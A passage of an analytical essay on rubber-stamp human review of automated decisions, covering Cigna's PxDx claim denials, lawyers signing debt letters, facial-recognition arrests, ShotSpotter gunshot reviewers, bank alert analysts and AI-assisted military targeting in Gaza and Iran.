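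Even by Cigna's account, the medical director saw the claim but not the patient's history. Two former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the claims lacked basic facts such as the patient's race and gender. Whether this matters depends on what the doctor is supposed to decide. The claim is enough to confirm that a code appears on a list, but the software has already checked that, so the doctor adds nothing. To decide whether this patient needed this test, the doctor needs the record, as the outside reviewer did in van Terheyden's case. If that is the doctor's job, PxDx review is a review in name only for patients whose circumstances the list did not anticipate.

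A doctor who wanted to review claims more carefully would have had little time to do so. Spending five minutes on each of the 300,000 claims would have taken Cigna's doctors 25,000 hours, the equivalent of about 78 doctors doing nothing else for two months. Muney said that reviewing each refusal by hand would mean hiring many more medical directors and would not be efficient.

The patients suing Cigna argue in part that their health plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and that California law also requires a licensed physician to decide. In March 2025 a federal judge let part of the case proceed. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that Cigna's own requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care was central to that decision. The judge dismissed the claim for the unpaid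 benefits, so a patient may have a right to a real review without having a right to the money.

Three of the six original plaintiffs, including the one the case is named after, turned out to have sued over a process, PxDx, that had not been used on their claims. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the judge accepted a Cigna medical officer's sworn statement to that effect, since nobody had sent them the letter that accompanies a PxDx refusal. Their mistake shows how hard it can be for a patient to know what kind of review took place.

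A fourth plaintiff left in August 2026, leaving two, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed giving the plaintiffs until the end of October to ask to represent other patients. A parallel case is under way in Connecticut. At that stage, no court had decided whether what Cigna's doctors did was a proper review.

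### State laws on software in coverage decisions

Some states have tightened their rules. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, forbids health insurers to let software refuse care as medically unnecessary. A licensed physician or another competent health professional must make that decision, and any software the insurer uses must take account of the patient's medical history and circumstances. An Arizona law passed in 2025, and applying from July 2026, requires a medical director to review each such refusal individually. The director must use independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on someone else's recommendation.

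Arizona's wording demands more of the reviewer because it describes what must happen before a decision, namely individual review and independent judgement. If a rule says only that a physician must decide, an insurer could try to satisfy it by having a physician click a button. European data-protection law makes a similar distinction. Neither state sets a minimum review time, though, and an inspector can enforce the duty of individual review only if the insurer records what the doctor opened. State insurance laws also generally don't cover employers that pay their workers' medical bills from their own funds, because federal law governs those plans.

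### Lawyers who sign for debt collectors

American courts have had longer to work out what a professional's signature means in debt collection. Federal law forbids a collector to pretend that a letter comes from a lawyer. In *Clomon v. Jackson* (1993), a federal appeals court applied this rule to letters that carried a real lawyer's name. Philip Jackson was the part-time general counsel of a collection agency that sent about a million letters a year with a copy of his signature. Christ Clomon received several of them about a debt of $9.42. Jackson had approved the wording of the form letters and the procedure for sending them, but he did not look at the debtors' files or the individual letters.

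The court held that the letters were misleading because a lawyer's signature implies that the lawyer has formed an opinion about the particular debtor. That implication makes the letter worth sending. In *Avila v. Rubin* (1996), another appeals court wrote that a consumer who hears from a lawyer "knows the price of poker has just gone up". The first court's principle is now known as meaningful attorney involvement.

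A lawyer must have looked at enough of the individual file to judge, as a professional, that the debt is owed and that the letter or lawsuit is justified, but courts have not set out a checklist for this review. In *Miller v. Wolpoff & Abramson* (2003), the court that had decided *Clomon* added that a client's word is not enough to show that a debt is overdue. That would rule out the kind of reliance that GMAC's affidavits depended on.

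But the rule requires only honesty, so a firm can comply by admitting that no lawyer has personally reviewed the account. In *Greco v. Trauner, Cohen & Thomas* (2005), the same court accepted a law firm's letter that told the debtor this. This is modest progress, since the debtor gets no better review than Clomon did but at least knows that the letterhead doesn't mean a lawyer has looked at the case.

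A lawyer who signs a complaint vouches that it has some basis. In 2014 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, sued the Georgia law firm Frederick J. Hanna & Associates for running what it called a lawsuit mill. The bureau alleged that software and support staff prepared the cases, that lawyers usually spent less than a minute on each, and that one lawyer had signed more than 130,000 lawsuits in two years. The firm objected that the bureau was trying to regulate the practice of law, but in 2015 the court let the case go ahead. The firm then settled, paying a $3.1 million penalty and agreeing not to sue without specific documents showing that the debt was accurate and enforceable.

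This remedy deals with information as well as effort, because the firm has to obtain the evidence before it can ask anyone to sign.

High volume doesn't automatically break the rule. The bureau brought a similar case against Weltman, Weinberg & Reis, an Ohio firm, and lost in 2018 after the judge found that its lawyers had been meaningfully involved.

### The arithmetic of review time

Dividing a person's working hours by the number of documents they signed gives the most time they could have spent on each, on average. The table assumes 160 hours a month, or eight hours a day, with no breaks or other duties.

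| Signer | Volume | Longest possible average | Time reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stephan, 2009 | 10,000 a month | 58 seconds | No estimate |
| Stephan, 2010 | 400 a day | 72 seconds | 5 to 10 minutes per affidavit |
| Busiest Cigna doctor, 2022 | 121,000 in two months | 9.5 seconds | 1.2 seconds, average for all doctors |
| One Hanna lawyer | 130,000 in two years | 106 seconds | Under a minute, as alleged |

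The third column is more useful for assigning responsibility because it doesn't depend on how hard anybody worked. Even a conscientious doctor could not have spent ten seconds on each of those 121,000 claims. An employer or regulator can do this calculation before the first document arrives, and a journalist can do it with reported approval times for targets in Gaza.

Speed alone doesn't prove that a review was nominal, because the time a review needs depends on what the signature vouches for. A person can see in a second that two dates differ, and Stephan might well have compared four figures in under a minute. But he could not have done everything he swore he had done, which included knowing that the loan documents were genuine copies.

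### Engineers and pharmacists

Some professions expect their members to look beyond the document they are signing. In the United States, a licensed engineer may put a seal on plans for a building or bridge only if the work was done under the engineer's "responsible charge". The model law that state licensing boards publish through their national council defines responsible charge as direct control and personal supervision. The code of ethics of the National Society of Professional Engineers likewise forbids members to sign plans not prepared under their direction and control.

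Unlike someone who checks a finished product, an engineer in responsible charge takes part while decisions are still being made, and so learns the reasons for them. The engineer is also likely to know what the structure is for, since nobody can calculate how strong a floor must be without knowing whether it will carry beds or bookshelves. Stephan received documents from lawyers he had no part in supervising, and the engineers' rule would have barred him from signing any of them.

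Pharmacists receive completed prescriptions from strangers. Under federal rules, a prescription for a controlled drug such as an opioid is valid only if a practitioner issued it for a legitimate medical purpose in the usual course of practice. The prescriber is responsible for meeting that standard, and the pharmacist who fills the prescription has a "corresponding responsibility." A pharmacist may therefore have to refuse a prescription even if it is complete and properly signed.

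Warning signs of an invalid prescription include patients who travel long distances, pay cash, or arrive one after another with prescriptions from the same doctor for the same combination of drugs. Most of these signs are not visible on a single prescription. Pharmacists can call the prescriber, talk to the patient, and check state databases of the controlled drugs each patient has received. The federal rule punishes those who "knowingly" fill an invalid prescription, but the Drug Enforcement Administration counts deliberately ignoring the signs as knowledge, so pharmacists gain little by not asking.

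The arrangement also keeps both the doctor and the pharmacist responsible, so neither can use the other's signature or check as an excuse. Such excuses are common when work is divided. At GMAC, each person's reliance on the next served as an excuse for both.

### What gives these duties force

A licence makes people careful only if a licensing board is likely to examine what they did. An engineer or pharmacist who signs carelessly can lose the right to practise anywhere, a penalty that an employer can't impose on a clerk or compensate a professional for. Cigna's medical directors were licensed doctors and the Hanna firm's signers were licensed lawyers, but a refused $350 claim rarely reaches a licensing board.

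Professionals also need the power to refuse and grounds for refusing. A pharmacist who declines to fill a suspicious prescription is doing what the law requires and can tell a manager so. An engineer can withhold the seal, and construction can't lawfully start without it. Stephan's authority to sign came from GMAC, and his routine gave him almost no grounds for refusing.

Even all of these together can fail. In 1981 two walkways in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed, killing 114 people. The steel fabricator had changed how the walkways hung from the ceiling, which doubled the load on a critical connection, and the structural engineers' firm had approved the fabricator's drawings without noticing. The engineers argued that fabricators customarily designed such connections, but Missouri's licensing board revoked the licences of the project engineer and of the engineer whose seal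 was on the structural plans. An appeals court upheld the decision in 1988. The rule made the engineers responsible for the connection, but it had not ensured that anyone did the calculations for it.

A pharmacist who fears losing their licence may also make the opposite mistake and turn away a patient in real pain, and the patient suffers for it. How suspicious a pharmacist should be depends on how bad it is to fill an improper prescription and how bad it is to refuse a legitimate one, but a licensing board will usually hear only about the improper prescriptions that were filled.

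An employer can also undermine the duty while leaving the licence intact. In a January 2025 lawsuit, the federal government alleged that the pharmacy chain Walgreens had pressed its pharmacists to fill prescriptions without taking the time to confirm that they were valid. It also alleged that the company had refused to share its data about prescribers with the pharmacists and had prevented them from warning one another about suspicious prescribers. Walgreens settled that April for up to $350 million. If the allegations are right, the pharmacists had the legal duty and the right to refuse prescriptions, but the company withheld information they needed to know when to refuse.

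## What happens to an output after a human has approved it

People who receive an approved output usually see that it was approved but not why. If the clerk from the matching office clicks "confirm" on a match she thinks is only probable, the next office receives a confirmed match. An officer there may mention it in a letter, and a lawyer may later quote the letter. None of them has looked at the two records, but each sees that more people have apparently accepted the match.

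The output gains authority this way although nobody has learned anything new about it. Later users may take "checked by a person" to mean more than it did. The clerk checked that names and birth dates agreed, but the officer may assume that someone established the claimant's identity. The officer may also count the clerk as a second opinion, independent of the software, though the clerk saw only what the software displayed. The person who formally decides may then have little left to decide. The EU's highest court has held that a credit score can itself be the decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

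### From a list of faces to a suspect

Facial recognition in American policing is a well-documented example. A detective uploads a picture of an unknown person, often a still from a security camera. Software compares it with a collection of photographs, such as mug shots, and returns the most similar ones. It can return candidates even if the unknown person isn't in the collection. The detective or a trained examiner then compares the faces and may pick one.

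The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) describes how Jennifer Coulson, an image examiner for the state of Michigan, picked Robert Williams out of hundreds of photographs as the man who had stolen watches from a shop. In a 2023 deposition she described the resemblance in detail, citing his facial hair growth and the thickness of his lips. Williams was the wrong man, and Detroit police arrested him partly because of her finding.

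Coulson's agreement with the software was weaker confirmation than it seems. The software had selected the photographs because they resembled the thief, so she was likely to find a close resemblance whether or not the thief was among them. A larger collection makes this worse because it contains more lookalikes. The pictures also could not show her where Williams had been at the time of the theft.

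The order of the candidates can also influence an examiner. The newspaper cites a 2012 study in which fingerprint examiners were more likely to make a false match with a print near the top of the computer's list.

Police departments often address these problems with a rule that a match is an "investigative lead only". It gives a detective someone to look into, much as an anonymous tip would, and the detective must find other evidence before making an arrest. Under that rule, an examiner can reasonably send a detective a doubtful match, because the threshold for a lead is low. The Michigan State Police say they rely on investigators to corroborate every lead. But an investigator who hears that a trained examiner has identified the suspect may think the hardest part of the investigation is done. In a 2024 settlement, Detroit paid Williams $300,000 and agreed that officers must collect independent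 evidence before they seek a warrant for someone the software has picked out.

### The arrest of Christopher Gatlin

In late 2020, two men beat a security guard, Michael Feldman, on a train platform near St. Louis. He suffered a brain injury and remembered almost nothing. The detective in charge, Matthew Shute, had blurry video in which a hood and a surgical mask covered much of one attacker's face.

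After months without progress, Shute ran a still from the video through a program that searches more than 250,000 local mug shots. The user manual specified a high-quality image. Under the city's policy, the results were "nonscientific" and officers were not to base any decision on them alone. The program returned several people, and Shute pursued one of them, Christopher Gatlin, a 29-year-old father of four with no apparent connection to the platform.

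In August 2021, officers showed Feldman six photographs. He narrowed them down to two, put Gatlin's on the discard pile and pointed to the other man. A second detective had him keep thinking and suggested he imagine both men in a stocking cap. Feldman then picked Gatlin. The detective said "Okay!" and told him to circle the photograph and sign.

This was the only evidence against Gatlin. In their complaint, police wrote that he "has been identified" and did not explain how. Within about a week, the account of the case had lost the facts that would have made a reader cautious: that software had proposed Gatlin, that the picture was poor, and that the witness had first chosen somebody else.

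Gatlin could not pay the $75,000 bond. He spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release. The video of the photo line-up came to light only when an officer mentioned it in a deposition, although a police report already in the file referred to it. A judge watched it in February 2024 and excluded the identification, and prosecutors dropped the charges the next month. Shute had told Gatlin's lawyer in court that he did not consider the method used to identify Gatlin reliable.

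Even a fair line-up would have been weaker evidence than usual. The psychologist Gary Wells told The Washington Post that software may find someone who looks so much like the culprit that a witness will naturally pick him. Suppose, with invented numbers, that police think there is a 50 percent chance their suspect is guilty, and that a witness would pick a guilty suspect 60 percent of the time. If the witness would pick an ordinary innocent suspect 10 percent of the time, a pick raises the probability of guilt from 50 to 86 percent. If the innocent suspect is a lookalike whom the witness would pick 50 percent of the time, the probability rises only to 55 percent. If detectives steer the witness towards their suspect whether or not he is guilty, it doesn't rise at all.

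### Police practice and the cases of 2026

The newspaper identified 75 departments that use facial recognition, and 40 of them shared records of cases that led to arrests. The records of 17 were too vague to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Of the remaining 23 departments, 15 had arrested people without any independent evidence linking them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies. One officer called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

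These departments keep detailed records and release them, so the proportion may be different elsewhere. The figure counts every department that had done this at least once, and does not show how often they did it or how many of the people they arrested were innocent. The newspaper knew of eight wrongful arrests, but most states have no law that explicitly requires police to disclose that they used the software.

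One of the eight arrests shows that even a correct match can mislead. Miami police arrested Jason Vernau over a fraudulent $36,000 cheque. He was the man in the bank's video, but the bank's investigator had sent police the wrong clip, which showed him cashing a legitimate cheque for $1,500. An examiner could not have caught this error by comparing faces, but police could have caught it by checking the time of the transaction.

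Known wrongful arrests involving facial recognition had risen to over a dozen by June 2026, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026). In July 2025, US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps, 50, at gunpoint in Tennessee while she was babysitting four children. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that she is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million. McConvey's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (2026) reports her allegation that Fargo police treated the match as sufficient grounds for arrest. The marshals had a warrant, and officers who serve a warrant from another state don't normally re-examine the evidence for it.

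The match can also come from outside the police. Burt (2026), in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*, covers a lawsuit over an arrest in which officers relied on a private security system. This adds another organisation to the chain, and officers may know even less about how its system reached the result.

ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Kentucky ruled in November 2026 that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Police in Florence had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the case after he showed that he had not been at the bank. The judge also refused to grant the detective immunity at this stage. The case has not gone to trial, so the allegation that the detective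 relied only on the face recognition match remains unproven.

Florence already had a policy that a match was only a lead. The 2025 survey included four arrests by its department on uncorroborated matches. The local prosecutor defended the arrests by saying that officers must be able to use common sense. The ruling gives a detective a personal reason to look for other evidence, which the policy apparently did not.

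### Sixty seconds to identify a gunshot

In gunshot detection, a human reviewer's answer can become evidence within a minute. ShotSpotter, which SoundThinking sells to cities, uses microphones on light poles and similar structures, usually 15 to 20 per square mile. Software judges whether a loud bang was gunfire and calculates its location from differences in when the sound reached each microphone. If one microphone picks up the sound a second before another, the source was about 340 metres closer to the first. *SoundThinking's Black-Box Gunshot Detection Method* (Max, 2023) points out that buildings complicate this calculation by reflecting sound.

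An employee in a review centre then decides whether to call the sound gunfire and alert the police. The company aims to finish the process in under 60 seconds. In confidential instructions obtained by the Associated Press, the company tells reviewers to consider the rhythm of the sound, whether the audio pattern looks like "a sideways Christmas tree", and whether they are certain. Reviewers may overrule the software in either direction, and the company said in 2021 that they disagreed with the software about 10 percent of the time.

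The reviewers have the recording, its waveform and the number of sensors that picked it up. They work in Washington, D.C., and the San Francisco Bay Area, so they can't check for fireworks at the scene or ask a neighbour. Many are former soldiers, police officers or musicians, and they train on hundreds of recordings. SoundThinking says, based on its own data, that the reviewers make the system more accurate. Geoffrey Morrison, a forensic scientist, told reporters that the company should test whether the software does better with a reviewer than alone. In a study he worked on, people were worse than software at recognising voices, though that is a different task.

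A quick decision based on limited information may be good enough for sending a patrol car, because a minute matters if somebody is bleeding and a wasted trip does little harm by comparison. But police and prosecutors also use the result for other purposes. By early 2023, company experts had testified in 250 court cases.

In one Chicago case, prosecutors charged Michael Williams with murdering a man in his car in 2020. Gunshot-detection software had classified a sound as a firecracker with 98 percent confidence, and a reviewer had relabelled it as a gunshot. The reviewer may well have been right, since somebody had shot the man, but a recording of a gunshot doesn't show who fired. According to Max, who leads the forensic science division of the county's public defender office, no witness or physical evidence implicated Williams. He spent almost a year in jail before a judge dismissed the case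 for lack of evidence.

The reviewer had judged whether a sound was probably gunfire, but the court had to decide whether Williams had killed a man. The reviewer's task didn't require them to record how sure they were or why they rejected the software's answer. The defence needed that information, and the company argued for more than a year that even its general instructions were a trade secret.

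### What the auditors in Chicago and New York measured

The Chicago Office of Inspector General examined 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021 for *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021). Police had recorded an outcome for 41,830 of them and had found evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 of those, or 10.9 percent.

The inspectors could link 1,056 alerts to at least one police stop. Officers stopped 1,740 people in these incidents and recovered a gun in 152 of the incidents. The records were poor, so the real number of stops may be higher.

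Officers also used alerts as evidence about whole neighbourhoods. The inspectors read a random sample of 72 further stop reports that mentioned ShotSpotter, and in 10, officers had cited the general frequency of alerts in the area. In one case, a man crossed the street, made a rude gesture at a police car and had something heavy in the pocket of his hoodie. The officers wrote that "many Shot Spotter alerts" and gang activity nearby led them to think the object might be a gun. They patted him down and found no weapon.

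A reviewer who labels a firecracker as gunfire expects officers to go and look, and perhaps to discover the mistake. But the mistaken alert still adds to the number of alerts in the area, and the next officer uses that number as a reason to suspect someone who lives there, which no reviewer had approved.

The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* found similar rates. In the months it sampled from 2022 and 2023, police confirmed between 8 and 20 percent of alerts as shootings. The table shows what happened in June 2023.

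| Result at the scene | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed shooting | 122 | 13% |
| Unconfirmed, no evidence either way | 771 | 82% |
| Unfounded, such as firecrackers | 47 | 5% |

Officers spent about 427 hours on the alerts in the last two rows. On average, they reached the scene of an alert 1 minute and 38 seconds faster than the scene of an outdoor shooting reported to 911.

SoundThinking objects that people misread such figures. Its *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* argues that officers may find nothing because the shooter picked up the shell casings or the witnesses left. The company considers an alert itself to be "digital evidence" of gunfire, and puts its false alert rate at 0.5 percent, citing an analytics firm it commissioned. It also says it alerted Chicago police to more than 800 gunshot victims whom nobody had reported to 911.

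The company is right that an unconfirmed alert is not necessarily false. New York's police made much the same point and added that later evidence may confirm a shooting, but they don't track whether it does. So the share of false alerts in June 2023 could have been anywhere from 5 to 87 percent. Even 5 percent is ten times the company's rate, although these figures cover only one city in one month.

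The reviewer's own judgement can't confirm that the reviewer was correct, so calling the alert evidence in its own right doesn't settle the matter. SoundThinking also argues that police would lose confidence in the system if it kept sending them to false alarms. But an officer who finds an empty street usually can't tell whether the alarm was false or the shooter got away.

The New York contract gave the company much more reason to worry about missed shootings than about false alarms. It measured performance as

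alerts sent / (alerts sent + missed shootings + shootings wrongly dismissed)

and set a target of 90 percent. In Manhattan in January 2022, the company sent 102 alerts, missed 18 shootings and wrongly dismissed 2, which gave it 102 / 122, or 84 percent. Another 78 alerts would have raised the figure to 180 / 200, exactly 90 percent, even if every one of them had been a firecracker. There is no sign that the company did this, and reviewers dismiss most of the sounds that the sensors pick up. But the police told it about each missed shooting, and it could lose money over them, while false alarms improved its score. In New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal*, the city's financial watchdog called this a significant incentive to over-report.

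Cities are still divided about gunshot detection technology. Phoenix has renewed a $6 million contract despite limited evidence that the technology works (Buchanan, 2026, *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech*). Chicago is looking for a replacement for ShotSpotter, and in November the city council gave officials 30 days to choose one or explain the delay (Lum, 2026, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*).

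### Bank reports without replies

Bank analysts who review suspicious transactions often don't hear about their mistakes, whether they dismissed criminal activity or reported legitimate activity. Software monitors customers' accounts and raises an alert when, for example, someone makes several cash deposits just below a reporting limit. An analyst reviews the account and either clears the alert or has the bank file a suspicious-activity report. In the United States, the report goes to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which makes it available to investigators.

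The analyst may never learn whether an investigator opened the report, let alone whether the customer was laundering money or had just sold a car. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has examined this problem more than once. Its 2019 report *Bank Secrecy Act*, named after the law that requires these filings, found that FinCEN and law enforcement gave banks some feedback on how useful their reports were, but not regularly or broadly.

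Congress then tried to fix this with a law passed for 2021, which told the Justice Department to produce yearly statistics on how agencies use the reports, including how often the reports contribute to arrests and convictions. The department asked the agencies for the figures, but none supplied them. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) explains that agencies largely don't collect such data, so FinCEN can't give banks comprehensive feedback.

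The agencies had therefore not recorded the information, so FinCEN could not have given it even to a bank that asked. Investigators have good reason to withhold some information, since a bank employee could warn a customer about an open case. That justifies delaying feedback, or telling a bank only how many of its reports were useful, but it doesn't explain why the agencies keep no count for themselves.

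### Why a reviewer needs to learn about both decisions

Under the same law, as Money Laundering News summarises it, FinCEN is to tell banks periodically, where possible, about reports that proved useful. If a bank hears only about those reports, its analysts can learn what a good report looks like, but not how many of the bank's other reports were a waste of time.

Suppose the bank did learn the outcome of every report. In an invented example, two analysts each review 1,000 alerts and report 100 of them.

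| | Reported | Reports that were right | Cleared | Crimes among cleared alerts | Share of crimes caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First analyst | 100 | 30 | 900 | 5 | 86% |
| Second analyst | 100 | 30 | 900 | 200 | 13% |

Without feedback, each analyst knows only how many alerts they reported and cleared. If they get feedback on every report, both learn that 30 percent of their reports were right. The second analyst misses most of the crimes, but the two still look equally good because the missed crimes are among the cleared alerts, which nobody investigates.

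The bank could find out by having someone thoroughly investigate a random sample of cleared alerts. In a sample of 50, the investigator would probably find about 11 crimes among the second analyst's alerts and none among the first's. This costs money, and even a thorough investigation will miss some crimes, but a small sample is enough to reveal a difference this large.

An analyst who never learns how cases turned out can still get faster, more confident and more consistent with colleagues. Managers can measure all of these changes, which may look like growing skill. But if everyone on the team clears the same kind of alert for the same mistaken reason, their agreement will hide the mistake. A new analyst will learn the habit from them, and no feedback from the investigators will contradict it.

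## Military targeting: approvals in seconds and warnings that did not arrive

Armed forces use software to propose targets, but normally require a person to approve each one before an attack. Nobody can reverse a mistaken approval after the attack, whereas Cigna eventually reversed its refusal of a claim. The reviewer therefore needs good grounds for approving a target.

In two recent cases, reviewers reportedly lacked facts they needed. In Gaza, Israeli officers approved names from a machine-generated list, knowing that approval meant a bombing but not why each name was on it. In Iran, the people who chose a building on an old military site as a target did not know it was a school, although an American analyst had noticed this years earlier.

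### Lavender and the 20-second approval

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham described a system called Lavender in +972 Magazine, which Israeli and Palestinian journalists run. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. They said the software scored nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It was trained on data about known militants and searched for people with similar traits, such as changing phones often. At its longest, the list of suspected militants held about 37,000 names.

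The length of the list depended on the cutoff score someone chose. One source also said the training data included some civil-defence workers labelled as Hamas operatives, so the software could have learned to treat a rescue worker's habits as signs of militancy. An officer who saw only that a man was on the list would not have known the cutoff or whose data had been used to train the software.

Early in the war, staff checked several hundred of the software's names by hand and found that about 90 percent were right. After that, according to the sources, the army let officers adopt the list without asking why the software had chosen someone or looking at the underlying intelligence. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day, and claimed to have "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The armed groups have no women fighters, so the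 main check was that the target was a man, which officers could confirm by hearing a voice.

This check could catch an error if a woman was now using the phone, but not if the user was a policeman whose calls looked like a militant's or a man who had been given a militant's old phone. If 10 percent of 37,000 names were wrong, most of those 3,700 people would have passed the check unless many of them were women.

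At 20 seconds each, one person could review the whole list in about 206 hours, or five weeks of full-time work. At ten minutes each, the review would take nearly 6,200 hours, or a little over five weeks for 20 officers working 60 hours a week. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so the actual workload was smaller. Longer reviews were therefore possible, but they would have slowed the bombing, and the sources described constant pressure to produce more targets.

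The officers knew how their approvals would be used. According to Abraham's sources, the army usually bombed these men at home, often at night with their families there, and in the first weeks it accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant. The reviewer in the face-match example could estimate p, the probability of a true match, but did not know the decision threshold. The Israeli officers could see that the threshold ought to be very high, but their only estimate of p was the average for the list.

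Whoever decided that 90 percent was good enough in effect made one decision about thousands of people. That person has more to explain than an officer who confirmed that a voice was male, even though the officer knew how little the confirmation meant.

The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying it did not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently. That requirement doesn't contradict the officers, who were describing what people did. Practice at GMAC also differed from the company's directive about affidavits.

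The denial about prediction is harder to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University. The head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, described a tool that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He added that people still made the decisions.

Later reporting has supported parts of the account. In December 2024 The New York Times reported, based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, that Israel had loosened its rules on civilian deaths and had used a little-tested AI system to find targets on a vast scale. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed after the Hamas attack of October 2023 but said it had followed the law. This reporting does not confirm the figures of 20 seconds and 10 percent, which still come from unnamed officers. Records of how long each file was open and what it contained would be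 better evidence on those figures than more interviews.

### From a naval base to a school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Counts of the dead range from 157 to 182. The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian harm, has identified 157 victims, 123 of them children, and puts the total at no more than 168. CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) cites Iranian state media for 168 children and 14 adults. The Associated Press understood state media to mean 168 people in total, so someone may have mistaken the total for the number of children.

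The school building had once belonged to the neighbouring base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's ideological military force. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) used satellite pictures to date the changes. A wall separated the school from the base by 2015, the two had separate entrances by early 2016, and an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017.

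American records were out of date. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains a database of potential targets, each with its own number and an office responsible for keeping the entry current. One of the newspaper's sources, who was familiar with the process, could say only that the office responsible for this site was probably either the DIA or the intelligence staff of Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East.

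Reports differ on what the military thought the building was. One source told The Washington Post that it was listed as a factory, and another mentioned an arms depot in the same area. CNN's sources spoke of a naval base. The reports agree that the people who planned the strike did not have the building recorded as a school.

A US official told the Associated Press that an American intelligence analyst had identified the school as early as seven years before the strike, but that the discovery was not shared widely enough among staffs and agencies. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports, citing a Los Angeles Times investigation, that the analyst flagged the changes in 2019 in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database. Others reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its entry.

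The material those later reviewers saw isn't public. If they saw only the old classification and a picture of some buildings beside a base, each review could have repeated the original mistake while making the entry look better checked. The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the military had used seven-year-old imagery. But a picture from 2019 should already have shown the wall and the play area, so the age of the pictures can't be the whole explanation. Someone also needed to compare them with earlier ones and ask why a naval facility would have a play area.

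The database itself made updating harder because it dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and The Decoder notes that congressional auditors had pointed out long-standing defects by 2020. The site was not a priority either. The New York Times (2026) reported that the DIA had historically paid more attention to Iran's missiles, and to China and North Korea, than to Iran's navy.

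In a July 2026 letter, Senator Kaine's office (2026) asked the Pentagon what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target and how the target is then reviewed. It also asked why the school stayed on the target list after American intelligence had warned that it should be removed. The claim that intelligence gave this warning goes further than the news reports. An analyst who records that a building is now a school may not know that it is on a target list, and so may have no reason to ask for it to be taken off.

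### The warnings that did arrive

The analyst's note did not reach the people who approved the strike because the systems were not connected, but other warnings reportedly did. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) summarises a CNN investigation in which three sources described repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence. Senior officers bypassed these warnings, and the sources thought this had contributed directly to the strike. According to Common Dreams, the reason given for this was "expediency".

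These warnings concerned the age of the intelligence, and nobody has reported that they mentioned a school, but they were still useful. Suppose, to invent a figure, that one military building in a thousand is converted to civilian use each year. Among 1,000 entries that nobody has checked for seven years, about seven would be wrong. A commander couldn't tell which seven, but would know that attacking all 1,000 without rechecking them would probably mean attacking several civilian buildings.

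Rechecking the targets would also take less time than "expediency" suggests. The Decoder reports that AI suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. If checking each one against recent pictures and a public map took an hour, 25 analysts could do it in a 40-hour week. Targeting staff may not have had 25 people to spare, and a week matters when a war is about to start. But the United States had been planning for a war with Iran for decades, and buildings stay in place, so analysts could have started checking them earlier.

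Other checks that might have caught the mistake were missing or optional. American procedure includes target vetting, in which analysts check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, but commanders do not have to order it. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. CENTCOM did review its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether the review included vetting.

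The Pentagon also keeps "no-strike lists" of hospitals, schools and other protected places. Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon's civilian-protection office from 2024, told the Associated Press that colleagues knew the list was out of date, and that work on it stopped when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office. The school was already missing from the list in the years before the cuts, so they can't have caused the original omission. But they did remove people whose job was to look for reasons not to strike. Jeffrey Stephan's routine at GMAC also left out any search for reasons not to go ahead.

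### The dispute over Maven

Maven began as the project for which Figure Eight's workers labelled training images. The Maven Smart System that American forces now use is a much larger platform, built by Palantir, that combines satellite pictures, intelligence reports and other data for planners. It also draws on Claude, Anthropic's language model. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the Pentagon used the system in the Iran campaign to identify the most important targets and to help choose the weapons.

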